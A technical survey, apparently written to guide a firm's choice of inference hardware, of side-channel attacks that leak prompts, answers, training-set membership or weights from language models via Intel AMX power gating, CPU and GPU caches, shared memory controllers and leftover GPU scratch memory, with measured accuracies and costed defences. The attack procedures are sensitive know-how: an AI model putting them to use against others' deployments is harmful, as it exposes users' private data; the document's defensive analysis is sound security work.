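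llama.cpp, for example, can use AMX for eight-bit integers but not for 32-bit floating-point numbers. Kalyanapu and colleagues also note that ggml, the matrix library underneath it, uses AMX only when it processes more than one token at a time. An eight-bit version of Llama-3 8B would then use the unit in prefill and when serving several users together, but not when decoding a single request.

### Five wake-up times

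Power gating means cutting the electricity to a circuit that isn't in use. Kalyanapu and colleagues studied how AMX does this by timing a single multiplication after pauses of different lengths on an Intel Xeon Gold 5420+. Right after another AMX instruction, the multiplication took about 50 cycles. After longer pauses, the time rose in steps to 600, 6,000, 9,000 and 20,000 cycles, the last being about 10 microseconds. The processor's power draw also fell in steps, from 142.08 to 138.49 watts, a saving of about 2.5%.

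The steps remained when the researchers fixed the clock frequency and when they disabled the core's general sleep states. These measures, which prevent some other timing attacks, therefore don't help here.

In an attack, the operating system alternates between running the attacker's program and the model on one core. On its turn, the attacker's program times one AMX multiplication, which takes about 50 cycles if the unit was in use a moment ago and thousands if it wasn't. The attacker needs no administrator rights, shared memory page or access to the model's output. The difference is also much easier to measure than a cache miss, which takes a few hundred cycles.

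A measurement shows only whether something used the unit recently, though, not which token or numbers it processed. The attacker's own multiplication also wakes the unit, so the attacker has to let it power down again before the next measurement. Full power-down takes about 20 milliseconds of idleness, according to *Exploiting Intel AMX Power Gating* (Kalyanapu, Dizani and colleagues, 2025).

### Networks that do less work on some inputs

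This information is valuable only if the model's use of AMX depends on something secret. Llama-3 8B puts every token through the same 32 layers, so the amount of arithmetic doesn't depend on the token. Adaptive networks, however, save time by doing less work on some inputs.

An early-exit network computes a confidence score partway through and skips the remaining layers if the score is high enough. A faster response would reveal the exit, so a careful operator pads the short path with dummy instructions until both paths take the same time. But ordinary dummy instructions don't use the matrix unit, so it powers down during the padding. The attacker's next matrix operation is then slow, which reveals the early exit.

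Kalyanapu and colleagues tested this on a six-layer network that recognizes handwritten digits and can exit after its second layer. When both paths took essentially the same time, they identified the path correctly in 99.72% of 20,000 trials. The signal weakens when the exit saves less work. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, the timings separated the two paths with a score of 1.0 when the exit skipped four layers and 0.85 when it skipped two.

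The second test used a mixture-of-experts model with two experts, a large one with 24 layers and a smaller one with 10 to 22. It ran one of them per input. The large expert kept the matrix unit busy for longer. The attack identified the expert with 100% accuracy, but only when the two differed by at least eight layers:

| Difference in layers | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| 8 or more | 100% |
| 7 | 98% |
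| 6 | 96% |
| 5 | 90% |
| 4 | 82% |
| 3 | 69% |
| 2 | 46% |

Random guessing would be right 50% of the time, so a difference of two layers is already too small to reveal which expert was chosen. Kalyanapu and colleagues say their model copies the design of Mixtral, a well-known open model, but Mixtral's experts are all the same size, and a token needs the same amount of arithmetic whichever ones it goes to. The 100% result therefore applies to models with very unequal experts, or possibly to those that use more experts for harder tokens, and is little evidence that the attack would work on the usual design.

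### From an early exit to the training data

In membership inference, an attacker tries to find out whether a particular person's record was in a model's training data. If a hospital trained the model on its cancer patients, a positive answer reveals that the person had cancer. Networks tend to be more confident about examples from their training data, so those examples are more likely to trigger an early exit. The attacker submits the record as an ordinary query and checks whether the matrix unit powered down early.

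For this test, Kalyanapu and colleagues used a 24-layer transformer that could exit after layer 12. They trained it on 784 English sentences and tested it with 300 others. The attack classified 81% of sentences correctly. It correctly identified 78% of the training sentences and wrongly flagged 16% of the others as training data. The same timing method detected early exits in a transformer with 100% accuracy, so most of the errors probably come from the loose connection between early exits and membership in the training data, not from the timing.

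An error rate of 16% matters to an attacker who checks many records. If 100 out of 10,000 candidates were in the training data, the attack would correctly flag 78 of them but also flag 1,584 others, so about 95% of its positive results would be wrong. The attack works better as one piece of evidence about a record that the attacker already suspects.

The result may not carry over to large language models either. *GATEBLEED* (Kalyanapu, Asher and colleagues, 2026), a later article with the same main title, labels the target a "billion-param LLM", but the dimensions in the original paper imply roughly ten million weights, not counting the embedding table. A model trained on 784 sentences can easily memorize them, whereas a large model trains on billions of sentences and repeats each only a few times. The 2026 article calls the 81% and 100% figures upper bounds for the team's routing method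 and noise level.

It also reports 99% accuracy for membership inference on the handwritten-digit network. This claim needs more support, because the original paper's results table gives a figure only for the exit decision, and a good digit recognizer is also confident about most digits outside its training data.

### The attacker needs the same core

Each core has its own matrix unit, so an attacker's program has to run on the same core as the victim's to make these measurements. Attacks on the last-level cache don't require this. Turning SMT off or using core scheduling doesn't help, because two programs can still take turns on the core.

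Containers often share cores. By default, Linux moves processes between cores as cores become free, and a container's limit on processor time doesn't reserve any particular core. Many cloud VMs have dedicated cores, but the cheapest types usually don't.

One variant does not require the attacker to run a program on the victim's machine. It uses Spectre, a weakness in which a processor guesses the outcome of a check and briefly runs code that it should have skipped. If that code uses AMX only when a secret bit is 1, the unit is already powered up for the next request and the server replies slightly sooner. *Exploiting Intel AMX Power Gating* reports reading one bit every 15 seconds over a busy production network, so a 256-bit key would take about an hour. However, the attack works only if the server's software contains code of this kind, and the paper reports finding none in real programs.

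### Timing that depends on the numbers

Power gating reveals when the unit last ran, regardless of the numbers it multiplied. Members of the same research group have also found timing differences that do depend on those numbers, and an attacker can exploit them without sharing a core with the victim.

Dizani, Ghanbari and colleagues (2025), in *THOR*, measured an average of 54,005 cycles for 1,000 AMX multiplications with no zeros and 38,747 with all zeros. They used this difference to find the zero weights in a network with a single layer and 64 inputs. A nonzero input takes longer than a zero input only if its weight is also nonzero. The attacker sends a random pattern of zeros and nonzero values, then the same pattern with the zeros and nonzero values swapped, and notes which was slower. Over many pairs, inputs with nonzero weights are more often nonzero in the slower pattern.

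After 5 minutes, 60% of the guesses were right, and after 50 minutes all 64 were. At that rate, 76.8 weights per hour, attacking a single feed-forward matrix of Llama-3 8B would take about 87 years. The attacker also learns only which weights are zero, not the values of the others. A deep network would be harder to attack because the attacker can't choose the inputs to its later layers. THOR is evidence that AMX timing can depend on weights, but it isn't a practical way to steal a large model.

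*FEATUREBLEED*, by Asher, Dizani and colleagues (2026), describes an attack on private data that a service adds to a request. A hospital's system might receive a patient number, look up the diagnosis and feed it to a network without showing it to the client. The diagnosis affects how many of the network's intermediate values are zero, especially after ReLU. The hardware finishes sooner when there are more zeros, so the client can infer information about the diagnosis just by timing the replies.

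The researchers trained a classifier to identify which of ten surgical procedures a patient had undergone. Its accuracy was 61.06% with AMX, 60.98% with ordinary vector instructions and 70.3% on an NVIDIA A100 GPU. Switching AMX off would therefore have given almost no protection in this test, and moving to a GPU would have made the attack more accurate. The researchers also measured operand-dependent timing in the A100's tensor cores, the GPU's matrix units.

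It is unclear how much of that accuracy comes from timing, because the classifier also received the service's answer and the patient's non-sensitive data, and Asher and colleagues compare it with random guessing. A separate test gives better evidence. As they enlarged a network from 336 to about a million weights, the timings became easier to tell apart and accuracy rose from 50% to 99%, apparently in a choice between two classes.

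Network delays make the attack harder. The timing differences were typically 20,000 to 30,000 cycles, while Kalyanapu and colleagues measured random variation of about 30,000 cycles over a single network link. An attacker could reduce this variation to about 3,000 cycles by averaging 100 repetitions. To prevent the attack, Asher and colleagues suggest delaying every reply to match the longest possible inference time, which slowed their system by 7.24% on average. This hides the inference time from clients, but it doesn't stop a program on the same core from probing the matrix unit.

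### What the manufacturers did and what a fix costs

The researchers reported the power-gating problem to Intel in stages between May 2023 and May 2024. They say Intel confirmed the findings and completed a security investigation. They also say Intel and NVIDIA confirmed FEATUREBLEED, but replied that they couldn't guarantee privacy against such attacks and recommended software defences. Intel Labs partly funded the research on GATEBLEED and FEATUREBLEED.

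In June 2024, Lenovo released a firmware update for the server used in the tests. The update removes the two deepest power stages, an effect Kalyanapu and colleagues describe as inadvertent. This stops the remote attack, because normal network delays hide the smaller timing differences that remain. A program on the same core can still carry out the attack, since it can distinguish 50 cycles from several thousand. *Gatebleed* (NC State, 2025), the project's web page, reports that later Linux kernels also show fewer stages. Results from the original test machine may therefore overstate the signal on an up-to-date server.

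Closing the channel completely means making the wake-up time independent of what the previous program did. Kalyanapu and colleagues measured the cost of several ways to do this:

| Fix | Extra power | Extra running time |
|---|---|---|
| Keep the unit fully powered | up to 12% | none |
| Hold it at the first power-saving stage | 8.1% | 2.5% |
| Hold it at the second stage | 5% | 11.1% |
| Keep it in the deepest stage | none | 35% |
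| Power it down at each switch between programs, below 10 switches per second | under 2% | under 2% |
| The same, near 1,000 switches per second | 11.6% | 30% |

They consider powering down at each switch the most practical option and say it raises power use by 2% to 12%, depending on how often the core changes programs. A server that mostly runs one model would be near the bottom of that range. But an operator can't simply turn this on. The original paper suggests that the operating system could do it with an existing instruction, while the 2026 article argues that software alone can't control the unit's power states. Either way, a tenant would have to wait for the provider or the manufacturer.

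### A CPU-only server with AMX

In the firm's design A, a container on a shared server, AMX adds a resource that a co-tenant can observe. It doesn't remove any, because the prompts, the embedding table and the decode table stay in the same memory and pass through the same caches.

With the firm's 8-billion-weight model, a co-tenant on the same core might learn when the server is processing a prompt and roughly how long that takes. This leak is minor compared with the cache attacks that recover text. AMX deserves more attention if the firm uses an early-exit network or very unequal experts, particularly if the training data are medical or otherwise sensitive.

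The simplest protection is to reserve whole cores for the model. This closes the power-gating channel to other tenants and keeps them out of the core's private caches, though not out of the last-level cache. If the provider doesn't offer reserved cores, the firm can configure libraries such as oneDNN not to use AMX. Decoding would hardly slow down, because memory bandwidth limits it, but prefill could take several times as long. The vector units also have a power-gating delay, but Kalyanapu and colleagues report that it is only about 150 cycles, less than a hundredth of the largest AMX delay.

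## What the host computer reveals when the model runs on an accelerator

The host computer can reveal information about a model even when the model runs on an accelerator. The accelerator has its own caches and memory, so the model's data no longer pass through the CPU's caches. This separation seems to stop cache attacks by leaving programs on the CPU or on another card nothing to measure.

Each step of this argument has exceptions. Every accelerator leaves some work on the CPU, and some accelerators share a cache with it. Even two separate cards can compete for the host's memory. Naghibijouybari and colleagues warned in 2022 that attacks by one component on another bypass defences that focus on the CPU. Studies from 2026 show what such attacks can recover from language models.

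### Turning tokens back into text

The CPU looks up each token in the decode table even when the layers run on a GPU. The part of the table it reads depends on the token, so the lookup leaves a trace in the CPU's cache. Weiss and colleagues used this trace to reconstruct answers.

The decode table is in the program's private memory, which rules out Flush+Reload. Prime+Probe remains possible, but a lookup touches only a few cache lines and is over in microseconds, so an attacker who measures at the wrong moment sees only other activity.

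Weiss and colleagues solved this by using one channel to time the other. The tokenizer library's code, unlike the table, is usually on a shared page, so the attacker can watch its decoding function with Flush+Reload. When the function starts, the attacker waits a few microseconds, then measures the level-1 data cache with Prime+Probe. In a test with 1.2 million simulated calls, this trigger detected 97.66% of the calls, with no false positives.

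To measure the level-1 cache at that moment, the attacker has to share the victim's core through SMT. The researchers also tried the last-level cache, but it was too large to measure in the short time available.

A single measurement gives very little information about the token. The level-1 cache has 64 sets and Llama-3's vocabulary has about 128,000 entries, so roughly 2,000 tokens share each set. A classifier that predicted the token from one measurement was right less than 1% of the time. Weiss and colleagues therefore sorted the tokens into 64 groups with similar traces and turned each answer into a sequence of group numbers. They then trained a language model to translate these sequences into English. This works because very few of the possible token sequences make sense as text.

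### How much of the text comes back

The results depend heavily on the test conditions. These are the success rates for the first 32 tokens of answers to general questions, with llama.cpp as the victim program:

| Test | Phi-3-mini | Llama-3 |
|---|---|---|
| Desktop with an 11th-generation Intel processor | 61.6% | 44.5% |
| Laptop with a 13th-generation Intel processor | 38.4% | 32.0% |
| Live AI agent (OpenClaw) on a local model | 30.1% | not tested |

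Phi-3-mini is a small Microsoft model with a vocabulary a quarter the size of Llama-3's, so fewer of its tokens collide. Only the last row comes from a model answering live. For the main experiments, the researchers recorded traces of individual tokens and arranged them to match existing texts, which removed most of the timing problems of a real attack. The attack's success rate on Phi-3-mini halved when the model answered live.

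The criterion for success was also lenient. Another language model judged each reconstruction and was told to accept partial or noisy matches in topic, style or structure. In one accepted case, the original began with "Fibromyalgia and Chronic Fatigue Syndrome" and the reconstruction with "Cyanobacteria and fungi", which would not have told an attacker the user's illness.

Stricter measures give much lower figures. With Llama-3 on the desktop, 7.8% of the openings and 0.2% of the complete answers were exactly right. The judge accepted a larger share of the complete answers (74.8%) than of the openings, probably because a longer text has more chances to match the topic. The attack is therefore fairly good at revealing what an answer is about but poor at recovering details such as a password or a diagnosis.

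### Why the process has to live long

The decode table's layout in memory changes each time the program restarts, so the attacker has to learn it from the same running process, by sending prompts and recording which traces accompany which tokens. Weiss and colleagues got close to their best result for Phi-3-mini in about six minutes, using 250 prompts that asked the model to repeat chosen tokens. Ordinary questions would look less suspicious, but it took 7,650 of them and about three hours.

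Training the translation models took longer still, up to 6 hours for the openings and 4 days for the rest of the answers. After a restart, the attacker has to start again with the new process. Earlier answers may still be exposed, because an attacker who had already recorded the practice traces and the victim's traces could train the models afterwards.

Unlike with the embedding attack, keeping the weights private doesn't protect the firm in the example, because the attacker can send prompts to the model instead of having a copy of it. Any paying customer can do this, but the customer would also need a program on the same core and a shared copy of the tokenizer library. Two containers with separate copies of the library don't share its pages unless deduplication merges them. Batching should also make the attack harder, because the server then decodes tokens from many answers in turn, and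 the tests reconstructed only one answer at a time.

Weiss and colleagues say that the embedding attack fails when a model fits in GPU memory, because the embedding lookup then also runs on the GPU. But most of the programs that Gao and colleagues tested left the lookup on the CPU by default. If the attacker can map the model file, the embedding attack is still better, because it needs neither SMT nor practice prompts and recovers more of the wording.

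### Protecting the decode table

Weiss and colleagues discuss several defences but don't measure any. Turning SMT off blocks the level-1 measurement completely, and core scheduling should have the same effect if it keeps other tenants off the core while the model's program runs. On a GPU server, the CPU does little except handle text, so the model would hardly slow down without SMT, although other tenants' programs might.

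Many recent Intel PCs combine fast cores that have SMT with slower cores that don't. Running the serving program on the slower cores would prevent the attack too, and those cores should be fast enough when the layers run on a GPU.

The operator can also shuffle the table at intervals or restart the program regularly. Both force the attacker to repeat the practice phase, but that may take only six minutes, so they slow the attack without stopping it. Reading the whole table for every token would hide which entry the program looks up. At an assumed 40 bytes per entry, Llama-3's table is about 5 MB, tiny compared with the weights, but this defence is untested.

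### A cache that the CPU and GPU share

*SLAC* exploits the 8 MB system-level cache that sits between main memory and both the CPU and the GPU on Apple's M1 chip.

The attack is possible because the system-level cache handles reads from the two processors differently. It is exclusive of the CPU's caches, so a line can't be in both. A line that the CPU reads goes into the CPU's own level-2 cache and moves to the system-level cache only when other data push it out. A line that the GPU reads normally goes into the system-level cache as well as the GPU's private caches. It displaces lines already there, and a program on the CPU can detect the loss by timing its own reads. If the GPU's reads followed the same rule as the CPU's, they would leave no trace in the system-level cache.

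The exclusive rule complicates the attacker's preparation, because a CPU program can't load its lines directly into the system-level cache. They go into level 2 first. The attack loads 65,536 lines, enough to fill the system-level cache, and then loads more data to push the remaining lines out of level 2. This takes about 7 milliseconds, and checking the lines takes another 5. If the attacker can also run code on the GPU, that code fills the cache directly in 0.7 milliseconds and with less noise.

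Apple doesn't publish how the M1 assigns addresses to the 4,096 sets of this cache, so the researchers first had to work it out. Earlier attacks on Apple's chips measured only how full the cache was. That could show which website a user had opened, but not which row of a table a program had read.

### Keywords and answers on the M1

The attack targeted two small language models, TinyLlama with 1.1 billion weights and GPT-2 Medium with 0.35 billion. Both ran in PyTorch on the GPU, including the embedding lookup. Doing the lookup on the GPU prevents the embedding attack from the CPU on a machine with a separate card, but on the M1 the shared cache exposes the lookup.

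| What the attacker recovered | Attacker on the CPU only | Attacker also uses the GPU |
|---|---|---|
| Keyword in the prompt, TinyLlama | 76–81% | 92–94% |
| Keyword in the prompt, GPT-2 Medium | 78–81% | 93–95% |
| Tokens of the answer, TinyLlama | 71–73% | 76–79% |
| Tokens of the answer, GPT-2 Medium | 79–85% | 84–89% |

The highest figures, 94.8% of keywords and 88.9% of answer tokens, both come from GPT-2 Medium with an attacker who also used the GPU.

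One row of TinyLlama's embedding table fills 32 cache lines, in a block of 32 neighbouring sets. The cache has 128 such blocks, each shared by about 250 of the model's 32,000 tokens. The model looks up one token at a time while it generates an answer, and the attack identified the right block about 99% of the time. The attacker then ran a copy of the same model to choose the most likely token in that block, considering only the 3,000 most common tokens. An early mistake can make later choices wrong, because each choice depends on the text recovered so far.

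In prefill, the attacker sees only which blocks the whole prompt touched. Each test prompt contained exactly one entry from a list of 1,000 diseases or 100 stock-market ticker symbols. The attacker had the list and tried to identify the entry, not reconstruct the prompt. The 94.8% is the accuracy of choosing the right ticker symbol out of 100.

Longer prompts would make this choice harder. If tokens are spread evenly, a prompt of 20 tokens touches about 15% of TinyLlama's 128 blocks. An unrelated four-token disease name then has about a 0.04% chance of falling entirely within touched blocks, so a list of 1,000 such names produces less than one false match on average. A prompt of 200 tokens touches about 79% of the blocks, and nearly 400 of the 1,000 names would match by accident.

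Timing is another obstacle. The researchers filled and checked the cache around the embedding lookup alone. In normal operation, the GPU moves straight on to the layers, reading about 2.2 GB of weights through an 8 MB cache. These reads would displace the attacker's lines and hide the trace of the lookup long before the 5-millisecond check finished. It is not clear how an attacker who doesn't control the victim could stop at the right moment. The accuracies are therefore better evidence that the hardware leaks than that an app could read a Mac user's conversations.

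*SLAC* also includes an attack on graph neural networks, which make predictions about items from their links to other items, such as friendships in a social network. To process one person, the network reads the data of that person's contacts, and an attacker can tell from the cache which data it read. An attacker running only on the CPU recovered 90% to 98% of the links in five public datasets, and 87% to nearly 100% of the reported links were real. The attack averages about 4,000 runs to reduce noise. At 12 milliseconds per run, this takes 48 seconds per person, or about 36 hours for the 2,708 entries in the smallest dataset. The attacker can choose the queries and repeat them at will, so the method suits a fixed secret like a graph much better than a conversation that happens once.

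The researchers tested only the M1. They expect the attack to carry over to the M1 Pro, M1 Max and M2 after some adjustment, but the M3 manages GPU memory differently and might not behave the same way. They call for a redesign of the caches but tested no defence. Turning SMT off or reserving cores wouldn't help, because the whole chip shares the cache. Keeping untrusted programs off the GPU would only lower the attack's results to the CPU-only figures.

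Software could hide the lookup by reading every row of the embedding table, as on a CPU. TinyLlama's table is about 131 MB, so the GPU would read roughly 6% more data per token.

### Two cards and one memory controller

Servers with several GPUs often give each tenant a separate card. *A Footprint-Sensitive Cross-GPU Timing Channel Through the Shared Host Memory Subsystem* (Song, Cao and colleagues, 2026) tests whether a tenant can still observe the neighbouring card. On the main test machine, the two GPUs had no direct link, and each was behind its own IOMMU, but both could use the host's main memory through the same memory controller.

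The attacker reserves a buffer in host memory and runs a program on their own GPU that repeatedly reads the buffer and times the reads. When the victim's card writes to host memory, its writes compete with the attacker's reads and slow them down. The attacker needs no special privileges and never accesses the victim's data.

The number of memory pages the victim writes to affects the attacker's reads more than the amount of data does. At a constant 4 GB per second, writes to a small region had almost no effect, while writes spread over a large region delayed the reads by about 80 nanoseconds. The likely cause is the IOMMU, which translates every address a device uses. It caches recent translations, but when the addresses are spread over many pages, it has to fetch more translations from main memory, and these fetches compete with the attacker's reads.

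The effect disappeared when Song and colleagues switched the IOMMU off and returned when they switched it back on, which supports this explanation. They didn't observe the fetches directly and could run this test on only one of their three machines. Leaving the IOMMU off would be a bad remedy because the isolation between tenants depends on it.

Only writes from the card to the host produced a strong effect, and a model that fits entirely in the card's memory sends very little back. The firm's 8-billion-weight model would send at most about half a megabyte per token, or 107 MB per second at the H100's maximum of 209 tokens per second. In a test with artificial traffic, Song and colleagues found no leak below about 2 GB per second. A small real model leaked weakly at 500 MB per second, so 2 GB per second isn't a reliable limit for every machine, but the firm's model would be well below both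 rates.

### Answer lengths and refusals

The models that leaked information used CPU offloading, which keeps some of the weights in host memory, usually because they don't all fit in the accelerator's memory. Such a model exchanges data with the host for as long as it generates an answer. The attacker measures how long the disturbance this causes lasts to estimate the length of the answer.

Song and colleagues learned the relation between duration and answer length from one victim process and tested it on a new one. When they fixed the answer lengths, the rank correlation between estimated and true lengths was 0.95 to 0.998 across five models of 0.5 to 14 billion weights. A correlation of 1 would mean that the attacker ranked all the answers correctly by length. When a model determined the length instead, the correlation fell to between 0.71 and 0.80.

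These figures also count only the processes in which the attacker could tell one request from the next. The attacker could do this in six of nine new processes. In the others, the measurements drifted or the software split single answers into several pieces. The requests had to be about two seconds apart, because at intervals of a second or less they merged. With two requests running at once, the attacker detected only two periods of activity in a series of sixty requests. The attack as it stands would fail on a busy commercial server, which rarely pauses between requests.

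The attack also requires the host's memory to be busy already. On an otherwise idle machine, the attacker detected nothing until it added its own memory traffic, which an operator could notice.

The same measurement can reveal whether a model refused a request, provided that its refusals are much shorter than its other answers. A refusal is sensitive because it suggests that the user asked for something forbidden. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, the results were:

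| Model | Result |
|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, 0.5 billion weights | 0.955 in one process, with 44 prompts |
| Qwen2.5, 14 billion weights | 0.65 and 0.82 in two processes; a third failed |
| Llama-3.1, 8 billion weights | No better than guessing in one process; two others failed |
| Mistral, 7 billion weights | Nothing to detect, because the model refused only 2 of 22 prompts |

The 0.955 comes from a single run of the smallest model, so it shows that the inference is possible but gives little evidence of how often it would succeed.

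A more realistic service showed no detectable leak. Song and colleagues tested vLLM, a widely used program for serving models, with LMCache, an extension that moves the KV cache to host memory. In four configurations, including one with 48 simultaneous requests, detection scored between 0.495 and 0.497, no better than guessing. The traffic peaked at 8.47 GB per second, but it came in bursts of about 16 milliseconds with little traffic between them.

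It is uncertain whether the bursts or the low average traffic prevented the leak. SGLang, another serving program, did leak when it kept weights in host memory, with a rank correlation of 0.996, although that test ran on a different machine. To judge whether a deployment is exposed, an operator should therefore check first whether the weights are offloaded, and then which program serves them.

Two cooperating programs can turn the same effect into a covert channel. The researchers sent 512 bits at 20 bits per second without an error. At that rate, sending a 256-bit key would take about 13 seconds, and sending the firm's 16 GB of weights would take about 200 years.

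### Defences for neighbouring cards

Containers and separate user accounts didn't stop the channel. Song and colleagues didn't test virtual machines, but VMs on one server normally share memory controllers too, so they probably wouldn't stop it either. A program on the CPU also detected a GPU's writes, with a score of 0.93, so the observer doesn't need a GPU.

Using separate memory controllers almost eliminated the interference. On a server with two processors, each with its own memory, a victim on the attacker's side delayed the attacker's reads by 336 nanoseconds, while a victim on the other side delayed them by only 0.3. The provider has to arrange this separation, placing each tenant's host memory as well as its card. Such a server can keep only two groups of tenants apart in this way. Song and colleagues didn't measure any loss of speed.

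Another test used padding, in which the victim always writes to the same large amount of memory. Without padding, an attacker could tell a small region from a large one with a score of 0.96. With 256 MB of padding, even an attacker who retrained on the padded traffic scored only 0.47.

This test concerned the size of the region, whereas the attacks on language models measure how long the writes continue. To hide the length of an answer, the padding would probably have to continue between requests as well, which would constantly use memory bandwidth. Moving all the weights onto the card, perhaps by storing them in 4 bits, looks better where possible.

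### What a separate card does close

When the layers run on a separate card, the CPU's matrix library doesn't process them, so an attacker can't find the layer sizes by counting the library's loops. The CPU's matrix unit also stays idle, so its wake-up time reveals nothing about the model. *SLAC* doesn't apply either, because a separate card doesn't share a system-level cache with the CPU.

Naghibijouybari and colleagues noted in 2022 that accelerators didn't run instructions speculatively, so attacks like Spectre don't work against the layers that run there. The serving program on the host is still exposed to these attacks.

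The order of the layers may remain visible because the framework on the host still calls functions to start work on the GPU. Hong and colleagues observed such calls only during inference on a CPU, so how much an attacker could learn from them on a GPU server is uncertain.

The embedding lookup stays in the CPU's caches unless the serving program moves it to the card, so the firm should check this setting in designs B and C.

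When the lookup runs on the card, the decode table is the main remaining target for cache attacks on the text. The firm can protect the table from Weiss and colleagues' attack by reserving whole cores for the serving program. This takes far fewer cores than in design A, because a program that only handles text and starts work on the GPU may need just a few.

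## Sharing one accelerator between tenants

In design B, the firm's model runs on part of a GPU and other tenants use the rest. Which hardware they share depends on how the provider divides the chip. With the weakest isolation, tenants take turns using the whole chip, and with the strongest, each has its own cores, cache and memory. Researchers have recovered a language model's answer from a GPU that two programs took turns using. They have also identified which model a neighbour was running, even under the strongest isolation.

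### Five ways to divide a GPU

Each core of a GPU has a small private cache and some scratch memory that programs manage directly. All the cores share a larger level-2 (L2) cache and the card's main memory. As on a CPU, programs use virtual addresses, and the GPU keeps recently used translations into physical addresses in small caches called translation buffers. Some of these buffers serve only a few cores, but the last level serves the whole chip.

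When several programs use an NVIDIA GPU, it normally runs them by time-slicing. The scheduler gives one program the whole chip for a moment, then switches to the next. Each program has its own page tables, so it has no address for another program's data. Beyond that, *GPU-Virt-Bench* (VG and PS, 2025) notes that time-slicing offers no isolation guarantees.

NVIDIA's Multi-Process Service (MPS) merges the work of several processes so they can run on the GPU at the same time. It suits cooperating programs better than unrelated ones. All of them must run under one operating system, and a failure in one can crash the others, as Colfax Research's *Sharing NVIDIA® GPUs at the System Level* points out. Wang and Oswald (2024), in *Confidential Computing on Heterogeneous CPU-GPU Systems*, consider MPS unsuitable for multiple tenants because it doesn't separate their address spaces. That reason applies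 only to older chips, because MPS programs have had separate address spaces since NVIDIA's Volta generation (2017). MPS is still unsuitable for multiple tenants, because their programs share everything else and use it at the same time.

A virtual GPU (vGPU) gives each VM its own driver and a fixed amount of GPU memory, while a manager program on the host controls the physical GPU. The VMs usually still take turns on its cores.

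Multi-Instance GPU (MIG), which NVIDIA introduced with the A100 in 2020, divides the GPU's hardware into up to seven instances. Each instance has its own cores, memory and part of the L2 cache. A provider can assign instances to containers, which then share one driver. On many systems, it can also assign them to VMs as vGPUs.

The last option is to give each tenant a whole card.

| Mode | Cores | Caches and translation buffers | GPU memory | Driver |
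|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time-slicing | All, in turns | All | One pool | One for all tenants |
| MPS | All, at once | All, at once | One pool | One for all tenants, plus the MPS server |
| vGPU, time-sliced | All, in turns | All | Separate amounts, same chips | One per VM, above a common manager |
| MIG | Separate | Separate L2 parts, but a common last-level translation buffer | Separate | One for all tenants, unless each instance is a vGPU |
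| Whole card | Separate | Separate | Separate | One per VM with passthrough |

Newer NVIDIA software also has Green Contexts, which limit a program to certain cores but don't separate memory or the links to it, so they are not full partitions. *Performance Isolation for Inference Processes in Edge GPU Systems* (Martín, Flich and Hernández, 2026) tested whether one program could make another miss its deadlines and found that MIG isolated them well. This is encouraging for security too, because a neighbour that can't slow a program down has less to measure, but a delay far too small to cause a missed deadline can still reveal information.

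### What a neighbour learns from taking turns

With time-slicing, two programs take turns on the accelerator, but each still affects the other. A program waits longer for its next turn if the other has work to do, and while it waits, the other displaces some of its data from the caches.

Wei and colleagues used these effects in *Leaky DNN* (2020) to spy on a network during training. Their program ran small tasks on the same GPU and read the chip's performance counters after each switch between programs to measure how much the victim's last operation had disturbed those tasks. Different kinds of layer left different traces. Training repeats the same layers thousands of times, so the attackers could collect many samples and reconstruct the network's structure. Since 2019, NVIDIA's drivers have by default reserved these counters for administrators, which makes this attack harder.

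A time slice on a GPU is long enough for an ordinary program to use nearly every set in the cache, so an attacker learns little by checking which sets the victim touched. A useful cache attack has to extract finer detail. *TIMESLICE-SANDWICH* (Kim, Lim and colleagues, 2026) describes a side-channel attack that exploits the time-sliced scheduler.

Tenants in separate VMs can still share hardware. Researchers built a covert channel between VMs on a virtualised V100 by having them compete for the card's PCIe link to the host. Jin, Guo and Zhang demonstrated the first side-channel attacks between VMs on virtualised GPUs, which don't need the victim's cooperation. They applied Prime+Probe to the translation buffers instead of a data cache.

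This requires the attacker to have precise control over its own memory pages, which the vGPU software makes difficult. Jin and colleagues found that memory allocated through a graphics interface comes in 64 KB pages and keeps that page size when a CUDA program imports it. That gave them enough control to fill chosen parts of the buffer.

### Spying from the next card

Some servers connect their GPUs through NVLink, NVIDIA's fast link between cards, and let them read one another's memory. In *Spy in the GPU-box*, Dutta, Naghibijouybari and colleagues (2022) studied a server with eight P100 GPUs connected this way. Data always went into the L2 cache of the GPU whose memory held them, even when a different GPU was reading. A spy on another GPU could therefore allocate memory on the victim's GPU and run Prime+Probe on that GPU's L2 cache.

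The attack identified which application was running on the other card and revealed the number of neurons in one layer of a network. Two cooperating programs sent 3.95 MB per second with an error rate of 1.3%. At that rate, malicious software inside the firm's server could pass all 16 GB of weights to another card in about 70 minutes.

Dutta and colleagues point out that partitions within one GPU don't protect against a spy on another. They didn't test this with MIG, which the P100 is too old to have. Their spy needed permission to use memory on the victim's card. A provider can deny that access by never connecting different tenants' cards, which would also prevent the leaks through NVLink traffic that *NVBleed* (2025) describes.

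### Data left in the cores

Unlike the attacks described above, which infer information from timing, LeftoverLocals reads the victim's data directly. Sorensen and Khlaaf of the security company Trail of Bits disclosed it in January 2024.

The leak is in the scratch memory inside each core. A GPU program copies data there to work on it quickly, and on the affected chips nothing erased the data when the program finished. The next program on that core could declare scratch memory, read it before writing to it, and get the previous program's values. Page tables don't prevent this because they protect main memory, which doesn't include scratch memory.

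In the demonstration, one user ran a 7-billion-weight model with llama.cpp on an AMD Radeon RX 7900 XT, while another user's program repeatedly copied out whatever the cores contained. It collected about 5.5 MB each time the GPU ran a program, or about 181 MB per question. The data included the vector that the model multiplies by its last matrix. If the model is open, the attacker also has that matrix and can redo the multiplication to find the token. Sorensen and Khlaaf report that this recovered the model's answer with high precision.

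The firm's own weights are secret, so an attacker couldn't repeat the last multiplication to recover the tokens. This is only partial protection, because a paying customer could send prompts with predictable answers and learn which vectors produce which tokens.

Sorensen and Khlaaf found the leak on GPUs from Apple, Qualcomm, AMD and Imagination, and not on those they tested from NVIDIA, Intel and Arm. The fixes varied:

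| Manufacturer | Response |
|---|---|
| Apple | Fixed in the A17 and M3 chips; a MacBook Air with an M2 still leaked at the time of disclosure |
| Qualcomm | New firmware for some devices |
| Imagination | Fixed in a driver release of December 2023 |
| AMD | An optional mode that clears the data between processes and stops them from running on the GPU at once; an administrator has to turn it on |

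A program can also overwrite its scratch memory before it finishes. This requires changing every GPU routine that uses such memory, and the compiler may remove the extra writes because the program never uses their results. On an unpatched or unknown chip, it is safer not to let unrelated tenants take turns on the GPU.

### The parts that MIG doesn't divide

NVIDIA's MIG should prevent most of these attacks, since tenants no longer share cores or the same part of the L2 cache. Its weak points are components that all instances still share.

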